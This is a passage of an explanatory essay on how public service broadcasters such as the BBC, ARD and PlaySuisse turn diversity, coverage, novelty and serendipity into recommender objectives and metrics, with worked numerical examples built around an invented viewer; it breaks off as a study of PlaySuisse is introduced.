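# Serendipity and Diversity as Objectives in Public Service Recommenders

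## Why would a public broadcaster not simply optimise for clicks?

Public service media are broadcasters, including their websites and apps, that work under a public mandate and usually on public money, such as the BBC in Britain, ZDF and ARD in Germany, NPO in the Netherlands and Swedish Radio. The European Broadcasting Union, their membership organisation in Europe, defines them as "broadcasting made, financed and controlled by the public, for the public", as quoted in the British Academy's *Rethinking the Principles of Public Service Media for the Digital Society Roundtable* (2022). For most of their history, these broadcasters chose what to offer people by drawing up a schedule. Many now also use recommender systems, software that picks a few items for each user from a catalogue too large to browse. Commercial companies developed much of this software to increase engagement, meaning measurable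 behaviour such as clicks, viewing time and return visits. Public broadcasters have other duties, and they and academic researchers have tried to write some of these into the software, mainly under the names diversity, public value and serendipity (the quality of a recommendation that is both unexpected and welcome).

### The remit

The duties that law or charter places on a public broadcaster make up its remit. In Britain the UK government's *BBC Charter*, which runs until 31 December 2027, gives the BBC the mission of serving all audiences with "impartial, high-quality and distinctive output and services which inform, educate and entertain". The BBC must also promote five public purposes:

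1. Provide impartial news and information, so that people understand the world and can take part in democracy.
2. Support learning for people of all ages, with specialist material for children and teenagers.
3. Show the most creative, highest-quality and distinctive output, and take creative risks, "even if not all succeed".
4. Reflect, represent and serve the communities of all the UK's nations and regions, support the creative economy there, and bring people together for shared experiences.
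5. Reflect the United Kingdom, its culture and its values to the world.

Click logs hold little information about the depth of the BBC's news, its creative risk-taking or the experiences its audiences share. Whether its news has a depth that rival services lack depends on what the rivals publish. A producer who takes a creative risk accepts that the audience may stay away. A shared experience involves many people's viewing, so it cannot be found in one person's record. The Charter nevertheless requires the BBC's Board to set performance measures of its choice, with targets where appropriate, for how well the services fulfil the mission.

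The duties are worded differently elsewhere (in Germany they come largely from treaties between the federal states), but the European Broadcasting Union has summarised what they share as six values: universality, independence, excellence, diversity, accountability and innovation. Editors have long applied such principles by judgement. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend?* (2022) draws on interviews in 2021 with 11 BBC staff who worked on recommender systems and with people at six other European broadcasters. The BBC's editorial guidelines then ran to 220 pages, and teams mostly worked from institutional habit rather than continually consulting them. The duty of impartiality applies to the BBC's output as a whole over time, so one programme need not satisfy it alone. A recommender needs something more definite, because it must give each item a number in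 order to rank them.

### How a recommender works

Most recommenders work in three steps. Candidate generation quickly and roughly narrows the catalogue (BBC Sounds, the BBC's audio app, had more than 200,000 items in 2021) to perhaps a few hundred items that might suit the user. One common method, collaborative filtering, picks items that people with similar histories have watched or heard. Content-based filtering instead picks items with labels, such as genre, similar to those of items the user has liked before. In the ranking step, a statistical model scores each candidate, often by the estimated probability that this user will click on it, and sorts the candidates by score. Re-ranking then adjusts the sorted list before the user sees it.

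Much of the adjusting is done with rules. In the summer of 2021, the rules on BBC Sounds removed items the listener had already heard, excluded certain genres and stations, allowed only one episode per series, and removed local radio the listener had not used before. The last rule makes sense for a listener in Leeds who has no use for Radio Cornwall, but it also prevents anyone from discovering a local station through the recommendations, even though serving the regions is one of the BBC's five public purposes.

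An invented example shows what ranking by clicks does. Suppose that an app has two places to fill and four programmes to choose from. The viewer, Maya, has watched mostly crime drama, so the system groups her with other crime viewers and estimates her chance of clicking from their behaviour:

estimated chance = (clicks + 1) / (displays + 20)

The added 1 and 20 give a programme that nobody has yet seen a starting estimate of 5%, which changes as displays accumulate.

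| Programme | Displays to crime viewers | Clicks | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New crime series | 1,000 | 120 | 11.9% |
| Football highlights | 800 | 64 | 7.9% |
| Opera recording | 0 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Documentary on water companies | 10 | 0 | 3.3% |

The crime series comes first because Maya's history groups her with people who like crime series. She would very likely have found it without help, but her click will still be logged as a success for the recommender. Football comes second because it is already popular. The app has shown it 800 times, and the clicks have raised its estimate well above the starting guess.

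Suppose that one crime viewer in ten would click on the documentary, making it a better choice than the football. Its poor start is ordinary bad luck, since the probability of no clicks in ten displays is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The app shows the top two programmes, the series and the football, to another 1,000 crime viewers. They get 120 and 80 new clicks, and the engineers update their estimates to 11.9% and 8.0%. The documentary's estimate is still 3.3% because nobody saw it, and it will stay there after every later round. The system has produced the data that confirm its own ranking, and it has lost about 20 clicks per 1,000 viewers.

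Engineers can address this problem by deliberately showing some neglected items, or by correcting the training data for how often the app displayed each item. These remedies make the click estimates more accurate, but the system still optimises for clicks. If only six in a hundred crime viewers would click on the documentary, a recommender with perfect estimates would never put it on Maya's page, however much those six might learn from it.

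Something similar seems to happen on real services. *Behind the Screen* (Benest, Birchall and colleagues, 2025) examined how easily people can find public service programmes on British streaming platforms. According to the account in informitv's *discoverability of public service media* (2025), BBC iPlayer viewers could find programmes about the arts, international issues and religion by searching, but the recommendation algorithms made those who did not already seek out and watch such programmes much less likely to come across them.

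### Objectives, metrics, rules and tests

Engineers can influence a list like Maya's through an objective, an evaluation metric or a rule. The objective is the quantity they train or tune the system to maximise, here the probability of a click. An evaluation metric is a quantity they use to judge the output. If the team counts the genres in Maya's list, it has a metric, but the list doesn't change until somebody acts on the count. A rule such as "at most one crime programme" changes the list directly, keeping a second one off the page however high it scores. Objectives and metrics usually rest on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about. A click is a proxy for interest, which is itself a rather loose proxy for how a programme on water companies might benefit a citizen.

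Teams can calculate a metric from old records or from live users. In offline evaluation, engineers run a new recommender on past data and check, for instance, how often its list contains something that the user went on to open. This takes few resources, and other teams can repeat it. But the records come from a service without the new recommender, and they have the same defect as Maya's training data, because nobody could have opened a documentary that the old system never displayed. An A/B test avoids this by randomly assigning live users to different versions and comparing what they do. Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the difference to the version, but the team still has to choose a suitable metric. If it compares click-through rates (the share of displayed recommendations that users click), the version with the higher rate wins. In user studies, which fall between these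 two methods, a small group looks at recommendations and gives opinions.

These methods can give different results. Channel 4, a publicly owned British broadcaster funded by advertising, had staff compare lists from competing recommenders side by side and pick the one closer to the channel's values, which included a taste for the unexpected. Greg Detre, its former chief data scientist, told the Ada Lovelace Institute that the eventual A/B test showed no significant effect. He thought this was because the existing system was already fairly good and the choice of algorithms was tightly limited.

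### Choosing the target

*The Case for Public Service Recommender Algorithms*, an October 2018 position paper by three BBC employees, Fields, Jones and Cowlishaw, points out that for a shop or subscription service, the recommender's goal follows directly from the firm's goal of increasing purchases or consumption. A broadcaster that relies on the same off-the-shelf software risks treating its audience as consumers first and citizens second. Choosing what the recommender should maximise is therefore a public service decision, even when an engineer makes it by leaving a default setting unchanged.

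Fields and colleagues drew on John Reith, who led the BBC in its early years and held in 1930 that the best way for a broadcaster to give the public what it wants is to refuse to make that its policy. They wanted recommenders to still be able to surprise people and to avoid narrow lists, even highly accurate ones. They also repeated media scholar Karin van Es's warning that a team that designs an algorithm for diversity undermines that aim if it judges the algorithm by other measures. As of 2017, the European Broadcasting Union and NPO were evaluating pilot algorithms by stream starts and average-minute ratings, the same measures that commercial services used.

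The argument persuasively establishes that clicks are a choice, but it is weaker on what should replace them. The scholar James Bennett had suggested asking how well public media connect people to new content, content they share with different audiences, new formats and valuable material from outside organisations. Fields and colleagues conceded that nobody could yet implement this, and they closed with ten open questions, the first of which was how to turn the values into tangible concepts. Seven years later, in *The personalisation dilemma in public service media* (2025), BBC researchers maintained that personalisation and public values can reinforce each other, but still listed metrics for public service optimisation among the things that research had yet to supply.

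The Ada Lovelace Institute distinguished public from commercial services by how their metrics relate to their goals. A streaming company may hold sincere values, but its final goal is revenue, which can be measured directly. A public broadcaster's goal is to fulfil its values, which metrics can only approximate. Commercial firms therefore try to maximise engagement, time spent and subscriber retention, while the public broadcasters in the study talked about reaching more varied audiences and being useful to everyone in society.

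In practice, a public service remit does not by itself make a broadcaster's recommender different from a commercial one. Spotify also recommends unfamiliar music, because novelty helps it keep subscribers. In 2021, BBC Sounds had four goals: to grow its audience, broaden it demographically, turn occasional users into regular ones, and make programmes easier to discover. David Jones, its executive product manager, said the top target was to reach 900,000 people under 35 by March 2022. Staff at several broadcasters described Netflix and Spotify as the gold standard, and the researchers concluded that public media were essentially adopting the commercial paradigm.

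### A broadcaster's peculiar position

Public broadcasters run much less risk than social networks of spreading falsehoods or abuse, because they recommend only items they have made or commissioned, which editors have already reviewed. Several people told the Ada Lovelace Institute that they trusted the recommendations for this reason, but the researchers thought staff had not always examined whether the recommender itself served the broadcaster's remit. Even when each item is good, the selection can be poor. Broadcasters traditionally balance opposing views over weeks of a channel's output, so a listener who receives one item at a time may hear only one side.

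Public broadcasters have always selected programmes for their audiences, and Sørensen (2019) cites the view that public media exist to influence what people choose to watch. Schedulers did this by "hammocking", which meant placing a demanding programme between two popular ones and relying on viewers not to switch channels. A page that ranks items by predicted clicks would put the demanding programme below both popular ones.

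A public broadcaster must also serve everyone, and average clicks can rise while some users are served worse. Suppose a new version raises the click-through rate by one percentage point for 90% of users and lowers it by eight points for the other 10%. The average rises by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1 points, so an A/B test on average clicks will, given enough users, favour the new version. A commercial service can choose its market and leave that 10% to other services, but the BBC cannot. Some BBC staff suspected that their recommenders worked best for users with typical tastes, though people in the field acknowledged that this was hard to prove.

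### The case for engagement

Public broadcasters still need people to use their services, because a programme cannot inform people who don't open it. Koen Muylaert of VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster, told the Ada Lovelace Institute that "you can only inspire people if they intensively use your products". Broadcasters also need wide reach to achieve universality. Ofcom, the British media regulator, reported in 2021 that viewers aged 16 to 34 watched 4.7 minutes a day of BBC programmes on subscription streaming services and only 2.5 minutes on iPlayer, where the BBC controls what comes next. Editors can promote by hand only a tiny part of a catalogue the size of BBC Sounds, but a recommender that predicts interest well can bring some of the rest to people who would like it.

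Legitimacy and money both make it hard for a public broadcaster to ignore its audience figures. Fields and colleagues, despite their criticism, accepted that public media need mass appeal to be legitimate. In the UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026), published on 1 October, a committee of MPs pointed to changing viewing habits and a fall in the number of people paying the licence fee, and warned that without change the BBC faced managed decline. At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the government had not yet decided how to update the fee, as Hibbs (2026) reported in *PM says TV licence fee must be "fair to everyone"*.

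Clicks are also a useful check on editors' judgement. Editors may be wrong about what people need, and if everybody ignores a programme they value, that is some evidence of a mistake.

It is less certain how much recommenders help to attract an audience. The Ada Lovelace Institute found little conclusive academic evidence that they improve engagement, and few interviewees could support their belief that audiences expect personalisation. Even if recommenders do help, the argument only justifies seeking a large enough audience, with enough people coming and returning for the rest of the broadcaster's remit to have any effect. Maximising clicks goes much further, because it means giving Maya a third crime series whenever she is slightly more likely to click on it than on anything else in the catalogue. A public broadcaster can reasonably give up some of those clicks. The fourth question that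 Fields and colleagues posed was how much accuracy it may lose in pursuit of something like diversity, which nobody can answer without first quantifying diversity.

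## How are diversity, coverage and novelty turned into numbers?

For years, researchers judged recommenders almost entirely by accuracy, meaning how closely predicted ratings matched the ratings users gave. *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations* (Vrijenhoek, 2026) traces the interest in diversity to 2001, when Smyth and McClave noted that recommendations were often so similar that they became monotonous. Smyth's later chapter *Case-Based Recommendation* gives the example of a holidaymaker who asks for two weeks in the sun and gets four offers from the same apartment block on the Costa del Sol. Each offer fits the request, but somebody who dislikes the first has no real alternative. To avoid the same problem, the television listings service PTV combined two recommendation methods so that science fiction fans would also get other programmes, according to Smyth's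 patent *System and method for retreiving database items with increased diversity* (2007).

*Diversity, serendipity, novelty, and coverage* (Kaminskas and Bridge, 2016) surveys measures of what it calls "beyond-accuracy objectives". Broadcasters have adopted much the same names. At ZDF, Grün (2023) listed diversity, coverage, serendipity and novelty as public value metrics, with popularity as a recent addition. Measuring serendipity requires evidence of how the user reacted, but the other metrics can be calculated by hand from the recommendation lists, the catalogue and some viewing figures.

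### A catalogue of ten programmes

Suppose a small service has ten programmes and 1,024 users, a figure chosen to keep the logarithms whole. One of the users is Maya, the crime viewer.

| Programme | Genre | Group | Users who have watched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New crime series | Crime drama | Fiction | 512 |
| Classic detective series | Crime drama | Fiction | 256 |
| Nordic thriller | Crime drama | Fiction | 128 |
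| Sitcom | Comedy | Fiction | 256 |
| Football highlights | Football | Sport | 512 |
| Documentary on water companies | Documentary | Factual | 16 |
| Film on water company managers | Documentary | Factual | 16 |
| Celebrity homes | Documentary | Factual | 128 |
| Regional news magazine | News | Factual | 64 |
| Opera recording | Opera | Music | 8 |

The documentary on water companies follows customers who complain about bills and sewage, while the film on the managers gives the companies' side. The recommender, which ranks by predicted clicks, produces these lists for Maya and two other users:

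- Maya: new crime series, classic detective series, Nordic thriller
- Tom: football highlights, new crime series, sitcom
- Ruth: new crime series, football highlights, classic detective series

### Intra-list diversity

Intra-list diversity is the average dissimilarity between pairs of items in one list. In 2011, Vargas and Castells, in *Rank and Relevance in Novelty and Diversity Metrics for Recommender Systems*, wrote it in the form that, in Vrijenhoek's judgement, has come closest to a standard:

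ILD(R) = 1 / (|R| × (|R| − 1)) × Σ d(i, j), summed over all i and j in R with i ≠ j

R is the list, |R| is the number of items in it, and d(i, j) is the distance between items i and j. The sum includes every pair twice, once in each order, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average.

The formula works with any distance measure, so the designer has to choose one. Vargas and Castells suggest subtracting a similarity score from 1. Smyth describes scoring similarity with a tree of categories, in which a skiing holiday is closer to a walking holiday than to a beach holiday because skiing and walking both belong under "activity holidays". The programme groups can be used in the same way, with a distance of 0 between two programmes of the same genre, 0.5 between different genres in the same group, and 1 between different groups.

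Maya's list contains three crime dramas, so all the distances are 0 and its diversity is 0. In Tom's list, football is at distance 1 from both the crime series and the sitcom, which are at distance 0.5 from each other, so its diversity is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.83. Ruth's list has two crime dramas and football, which gives (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. The mean diversity for the three users is 0.50.

### Coverage, novelty and popularity bias

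Coverage is the share of the recommendable catalogue that the system recommends to at least one user. Ge, Delgado-Battenfeld and Jannach (2010), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give this formula for it, under the name of catalogue coverage:

coverage = |L₁ ∪ L₂ ∪ … ∪ L_N| / |I|

L₁ to L_N are the lists the system produced during the measurement period, I is the catalogue, and the union sign means each programme counts once however many lists contain it. The lists for Maya, Tom and Ruth have nine places but only five different programmes, so coverage is 5/10, or 50%. The result depends on how many lists the engineers collect. One list of three programmes can cover at most 30% of this catalogue, and a busy service will cover more in a month than in an hour. Ge and colleagues therefore recommend checking how many lists it takes for the figure to settle.

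Novelty expresses how little known or rarely watched the recommended items are. Zhou, Kuscsik and colleagues (2008), in *Solving the apparent diversity-accuracy dilemma of recommender systems*, measured it by self-information, a quantity from information theory that is larger for less probable events:

novelty of item i = log₂(u / kᵢ)

Here u is the number of users and kᵢ is the number who already have the item or, for a broadcaster, the number who have watched it. Each halving of the audience adds one bit to an item's novelty. The new crime series scores log₂(1,024 / 512) = 1, the documentary on water companies scores log₂(1,024 / 16) = 6, and the opera scores 7. The novelty of a list is the average for its items, so Maya's is (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2. Tom's and Ruth's are both (1 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1.33, and the mean of the three lists is 1.56.

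This kind of novelty is relative to the whole audience. Football scores low even for Maya, who never watches it, and the opera scores high even for someone who has seen every other opera on the service. Vargas and Castells also proposed a personal version, the average distance between the recommended items and those in the user's history. Football would be very novel for Maya by that measure.

Popularity bias, the tendency to recommend what is already popular, has no agreed measure. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) found that researchers most often used the average popularity of the recommended items and the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, but that many other measures appeared in only one paper. A simple option is the share of recommendations drawn from the most popular items. *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs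 with a Light Carbon Footprint* (Hauck, Huber and colleagues, 2025), a study of ARD's video service, set the boundary at the top 2%. Our example has only ten programmes, so we use the top two, the new crime series and the football. They fill five of the nine places, or 56%.

Random picks from this catalogue would give a popularity share of about 20%, the natural baseline. At ARD, random lists scored 44.5% because the programmes eligible for recommendation were more popular than the stock as a whole. A share of 50% could therefore be bad on one service and nearly as low as possible on another.

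An average for the whole service can also hide differences between users. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), a live test of news recommendations, reported three measures of popularity bias. All three were lower with personalisation than without it, but the bias was greatest for the least active readers, about whom a recommender has the least information.

### Changing one programme

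If the documentary on water companies replaces the Nordic thriller in Maya's list, the distances become 0, 1 and 1, so the list's diversity rises from 0 to 0.67. Its novelty rises from 2 to (1 + 2 + 6) / 3 = 3. Coverage stays at 50%, because one programme joins the recommended set and another leaves it. The popularity share also stays the same, because neither programme is in the top two. Average popularity would change, because the mean audience of the nine recommendations falls from 384 users to 372.

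If Maya gets the football highlights instead, the diversity of her list again rises to 0.67. But Tom and Ruth already had football and nobody else had the thriller, so coverage falls to 40% and the popularity share rises to 67%. The table below adds two more extreme cases. In one, everybody gets the new crime series, football and opera. In the other, Maya keeps her three crime dramas, Ruth gets the three documentaries, and Tom gets football, the sitcom and the regional news.

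| Lists | Mean intra-list diversity | Coverage | Mean novelty (bits) | Share from top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 50% | 1.56 | 56% |
| Maya: water documentary for thriller | 0.72 | 50% | 1.89 | 56% |
| Maya: football for thriller | 0.72 | 40% | 1.33 | 67% |
| Same list for everybody | 1.00 | 30% | 3.00 | 67% |
| Specialised lists | 0.33 | 90% | 3.11 | 22% |

Giving everybody the same list produces the highest possible diversity and the lowest possible coverage. With specialised lists, nearly the whole catalogue reaches someone, but two of the three users get only one genre. Intra-list diversity describes a single list (the table shows averages over the three users' lists), whereas coverage and popularity bias describe the system's output across users. Measures at these two levels can move in opposite directions on real services too. Bengani, Stray and Thorburn (2023),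 in *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?*, cite an experiment at Spotify in which personalised podcast recommendations reduced the diversity of what individuals streamed by 11.5% but raised the diversity of all podcast streams combined by almost 6%.

A broadcaster that wants to "increase diversity" must therefore decide whether it means more variety for each person or a wider range of programmes across the audience. A remit can justify both. A duty to inform every citizen is a reason to care about the variety in Maya's list, while a broadcaster that must also support the creative economy in the regions should care whether regional programmes reach anyone.

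### What counts as different

Suppose Maya's third programme were the film on the water company managers instead of the documentary about their customers. The table's second row would stay the same, because the two films have the same genre and number of viewers, but the list would contain the companies' defence instead of the customers' complaints. If the third programme were *Celebrity homes*, whose purpose has little to do with informing citizens, intra-list diversity would still be 0.72 and coverage 50%. Novelty would be lower, but only because more people have watched that programme. All four metrics would also stay the same if the documentary were full of errors.

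Vrijenhoek points out that the formula for intra-list diversity doesn't define what makes two items different or how much difference is right, and that it covers only the current list. A team must decide all of this separately. Because the formula doesn't include the programmes Maya watched yesterday, she could get the same varied list every evening and its diversity score would stay the same.

The choice of distance can even reverse a comparison. A common alternative to genre labels is a text embedding, in which a language model converts each programme's description into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. Engineers usually measure the similarity of two lists by the cosine of the angle between them and subtract it from 1 to get a distance. Suppose the new crime series is about city gangs, the classic detective series about murders in country houses,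 and the Nordic thriller about a poisoned reservoir. An embedding might put each pair at a distance of 0.6. Suppose also that this week's regional news magazine is about a polluted river, and that the embedding gives distances of 0.3 between the thriller and the water documentary, 0.4 between the thriller and the magazine, and 0.2 between the documentary and the magazine.

| List | Diversity by genre | Diversity by embedding |
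|---|---|---|
| Crime series, detective series, thriller | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Thriller, water documentary, regional news | 0.83 | 0.30 |

The second list is far more diverse by genre, and the first is far more diverse by embedding. The genre labels distinguish forms of programme and the embedding distinguishes subjects, and an editor might care about either. But neither is likely to separate the two water films properly. They share a genre, and an embedding would probably place them close together because their descriptions would both be about pipes, bills and sewage.

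A live experiment on the Dutch news site NU.nl shows a similar disagreement. Verachtert, Falk and Bauer (2026), in *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates*, compared a method that takes articles from each of the site's six main topics in turn with methods that use the articles' text. Taking topics in turn raised the most common number of topics among the first five articles from two to five. Average textual similarity fell only from 0.17 to 0.16, since stories under "General", "Sports" and "Media & Culture" could all be about the same celebrity. A method using embeddings from BERT, a language model, reduced textual similarity to 0.11 but most often gave three topics. Editors could easily understand the topic method, but it forced irrelevant topics into the lists because there were so few topics.

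ARD measures diversity with embeddings of programme metadata. Hauck and colleagues describe the measure as the average pairwise cosine similarity. High values would then mean that the programmes are alike, but they treat high values as diverse, so they presumably subtracted the similarity from 1. Random lists scored 0.71 and personalised ones about 0.6. Most lists fall in a narrow part of the scale's theoretical range, and it is hard to say how much a difference of 0.02 would mean to a viewer.

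Distance alone is also a poor guide to the quality of a list. Vargas and Castells found that random recommendations scored highest, apart from a few near ties, on diversity and novelty metrics that ignored whether the user would like the items. They therefore weighted each item by its estimated relevance to the user, and could also give more weight to items near the top of the list, where people are more likely to look. In a test on film ratings, they shuffled an ordinary model's 500 best recommendations. For the first 50 films, shuffling raised plain intra-list diversity slightly, from 0.716 to 0.728, but lowered the relevance-weighted version from 0.047 to 0.012. The weighted metric describes useful variety better, but it again depends on the user's predicted taste. A documentary that Maya is unlikely to choose therefore adds little to the measured diversity of her list, even if it is the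 programme a public broadcaster most wants her to come across.

### From a metric to a recommendation

A broadcaster can report these metrics, as ZDF does on a public website, where the importance of each varies with the use case. It can also use them to choose between models. According to *Recommender Systems* (2023), an introduction to the field, engineers usually use offline metrics to shortlist a few models for A/B tests, which typically take weeks, although offline and live results often correlate weakly or not at all.

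Diversity metrics can help in choosing a model, because models with similar accuracy may recommend quite different things. When Vrijenhoek trained several recommenders on a public news dataset from Microsoft, one favoured sport, and another almost always placed food and recipe articles among its first three recommendations. Accuracy tests can also favour popular items. Zhou and colleagues hid a tenth of the links between users and the items those users had collected, then checked how well each algorithm recovered them. Since popular items have more links, a plain popularity ranking beat an algorithm designed to find little-known items. When the researchers hid only links to little-known items, that algorithm beat the popularity ranking. They then combined it with an accurate algorithm that favoured popular items, and improved both accuracy and diversity by adjusting the mixture.

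The choice of metric can determine which model ranks best. In ARD's comparison, the personalised model with the highest coverage had the lowest intra-list diversity.

Re-ranking uses the metric more directly, to build the list itself. Smyth's chapter describes a method called bounded greedy selection. "Greedy" means that the program takes the best available item at each step and never goes back on a choice. To choose k items, it works as follows:

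1. Take the b × k candidates with the highest relevance scores, where b is a number above 1.
2. Put the candidate with the highest score in the list.
3. For each remaining candidate, calculate its average distance from the items already in the list, and multiply this by its relevance score. The product is the candidate's "quality".
4. Add the candidate with the highest quality.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list has k items.

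For Maya, let k = 3 and b = 2, so that there are six candidates. Dividing every programme's click estimate by that of the new crime series gives relevance scores with a maximum of 1. The crime series goes in first. The remaining calculations use the genre distances:

| Candidate | Relevance | Distance from crime series | Quality | Average distance from crime series and football | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
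| Classic detective series | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Nordic thriller | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Football highlights | 0.66 | 1 | **0.66** | in the list | |
| Sitcom | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.75 | **0.47** |
| Opera recording | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 |

Football takes second place and the sitcom third. Average relevance falls from 0.90 to 0.76, and intra-list diversity rises from 0 to 0.83. Smyth reports a better trade-off in a holiday recommender, where the method made the top three offers 50% more diverse and reduced their similarity to the customer's request by less than 10%.

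Maya now has the same three programmes as Tom. Across the three users, coverage has fallen from 50% to 40%, and the share of places going to the two most popular programmes has risen from 56% to 67%. The re-ranker made her list more diverse, but it had no information about the other users' lists, and popular programmes from other genres are an easy way to add variety without losing much relevance.

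Re-ranking has not helped the documentary on water companies either. Its relevance score of 0.28 is too low for the first six, so it is never a candidate for re-ranking. Bengani and colleagues point out more generally that a later diversification step cannot help if the candidates lack variety. Engineers could increase b to include the documentary, but it would still lose to more relevant programmes, because its quality would be 0.28 at an average distance of 1 from the crime series and football.

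The result also depends on how the formula combines relevance and distance. Smyth's patent includes a version with a weighted sum:

quality = α × relevance + (1 − α) × average distance

With α = 0.5, the opera takes third place in Maya's list. At 0.7 the classic detective series takes it, and at 0.9 she gets her original three crime dramas back. The value of α determines how much relevance is given up for diversity, which is the trade-off that Fields and colleagues wanted someone to specify. The formula gives no reason to prefer one value over another, so someone at the broadcaster has to choose it.

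NU.nl used a different greedy procedure, which starts with twice as many articles as it needs and repeatedly removes the one most similar to all the others. This took 50 to 75 milliseconds, fast enough for a live site, but the procedure doesn't consider relevance after the initial selection. If it were applied to Maya's six candidates using genre distances, the three crime dramas would tie for removal, and it could remove the one she is most likely to enjoy.

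Verachtert and colleagues used similarity scores only to check that their methods had changed the lists as intended, and judged effectiveness by what readers did. This is sensible when re-ranking by a metric. The procedure for Maya, for example, selects programmes partly for their distance from one another, so a rise in intra-list diversity shows that the software works but is no evidence that she is better informed.

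## Can serendipity be measured and used as a target?

To measure whether a recommendation is both unexpected and welcome, a team needs evidence of what the viewer expected and how she reacted. Many researchers also require the item to be new to her. *Serendipity in Recommender Systems* (Kotkov, 2018) defines serendipitous items as "relevant, novel and unexpected to a user". *What Is Serendipity?* (Binst, Michiels and Smets, 2025) cites two literature reviews that found this definition to be the most common.

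Each part excludes some recommendations that an accuracy test would count as successes. In one of Kotkov's examples, a film service suggests *The Shawshank Redemption* to someone who has already seen and loved it. The user's high rating improves the system's accuracy, but the user hasn't found anything new to watch. An accuracy test would also count recommending the new crime series to Maya as a success, though she would have found it without help. Users can enjoy an item without valuing its recommendation, and click logs record only their response to the item.

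### The formula and its baseline

Ge and colleagues gave the formula that many later studies have used:

serendipity = Σ u(i) / N, summed over all i in RS \ PM

RS is the recommender's list, and PM is the list from a "primitive prediction model", a simple baseline that stands in for what the user expects. RS \ PM is the set of unexpected items, those in RS but not in PM, and N is the number of them. u(i) is 1 if the user found item i useful and 0 if not. The score is the share of unexpected recommendations that the user found useful.

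The formula works with any baseline. Suppose the service recommends four programmes from the ten-programme catalogue to Maya, the crime viewer, and she likes two of them. One possible baseline lists the four most-watched programmes: the new crime series, football, the classic detective series and the sitcom. Another lists the four programmes closest to crime drama in the category tree, which are the three crime dramas and the sitcom.

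| Recommended to Maya | Did she like it? | In the popularity baseline? | In the genre baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic thriller | Yes | No | Yes |
| Football highlights | No | Yes | No |
| Documentary on water companies | Yes | No | No |
| Opera recording | No | No | No |

Against the popularity baseline, the thriller, the documentary and the opera are unexpected. Maya liked two of the three, so the score is 2/3. Against the genre baseline, football replaces the thriller among the unexpected programmes, and the score falls to 1/3. The recommendations and Maya's opinions are unchanged, and the two baselines differ by only one programme. The length of the baseline also affects the score. If the popularity baseline lists the six most-watched programmes, it includes the thriller, and the score becomes 1/2.

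The popularity baseline also contradicts Ge and colleagues' own idea of serendipity. They write that an unknown action film is merely novel for an action fan, who might have found it without help, whereas a documentary that the fan unexpectedly enjoys is serendipitous. By the same reasoning, a thriller should not count as serendipitous for Maya. The genre baseline has the opposite problem, since a football programme that half the users have watched would count if she liked it. A broadcaster could treat a programme as expected if either baseline contains it, which leaves the documentary and the opera and gives a score of 0.50.

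Dividing by the number of unexpected items can also give a higher score to a list with fewer welcome surprises. A list with three expected crime dramas and one welcome surprise scores 1.00, while a list with four surprises, three of them welcome, scores 0.75. *Can Large Language Models Assess Serendipity in Recommender Systems?* (2024) describes a variant that divides by the list's length. The scores then become 0.25 and 0.75, which seems to describe the two lists better. Anyone comparing serendipity scores from two broadcasters would need to know both the baseline and the divisor.

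### How the click comes back

Ge and colleagues wanted users to judge usefulness. They proposed an experiment in which people hear up to 30 seconds of each recommended song, without its title or artist, and then say whether they already knew it and whether they liked it. A broadcaster cannot question every viewer about every recommendation, so it will usually infer usefulness from a click or a completed viewing. Half of a metric that was meant to go beyond engagement is then based on engagement data.

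This matters most when engineers use the score as an objective. Suppose they train Maya's recommender to maximise clicks on unexpected programmes. With the popularity baseline, it picks the Nordic thriller, which has the highest estimated chance of a click (9.5%) of any programme outside the baseline. With the genre baseline, it picks football, at 7.9%. It does not pick the documentary on water companies, at 3.3%, with either baseline. The recommender still ranks by predicted clicks, but excludes four programmes. Excluding them changes what Maya sees, so the objective is not entirely circular, but it still favours the unexpected programmes she is estimated to be most likely to click.

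Completed viewing is better evidence than a click that a viewer liked a programme, since a misleading title can attract clicks. But it favours short programmes, because people finish a ten-minute programme more easily than a two-hour opera.

The problem is worse in offline tests, because users opened the recorded items without the new recommender's help. Kotkov describes serendipitous items as ones that users would not find themselves, so a match between a recommendation and these records is partly evidence against serendipity.

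Vente, Peirsman and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the formulas in *SPADE*. They place every item on a chart by its popularity and by its similarity to the user's history, which they measure by how often the same people choose both items. They draw a boundary through the items that no other item beats on both measures, and items further from this boundary score as more serendipitous. To exclude irrelevant items, they average the distances only over recommendations that the user interacted with in the held-out records. One high scorer was *Retroactive*, a little-known 1997 science fiction film watched by somebody who mostly chose drama, crime and thrillers. Vente and colleagues took the viewing as proof that the film was relevant to that user.

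They compared five algorithms, including one that recommended items at random, on five datasets of films, news and academic references. On a score that measured only how far the lists departed from a popularity baseline, the random recommender came first on all five datasets, even though its accuracy was close to zero. On SPADE it came last on all five. But SPADE also ranked the algorithms in the same order as the ordinary accuracy measure on every dataset, so an engineer would have made the same choice using accuracy alone. The rankings probably match because a recommender with few hits has few distances to average, so the number of hits outweighs how surprising they are.

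### The PlaySuisse study

Public service media have also tried to build serendipity into recommenders, for example at PlaySuisse, a streaming service that the Swiss public broadcaster SRG SSR launched in 2020. Its remit in a multilingual country gives surprise a fairly clear purpose, which is to introduce people to programmes from other regions. *Serendipity and Diversity Boosting for Personalized Streaming Media Recommendation* (Manzo, Pannatier and colleagues, 2023) used data from 2021, the service's first full year, covering 1,855 films, series and documentaries and more than 3.6 million viewing records.

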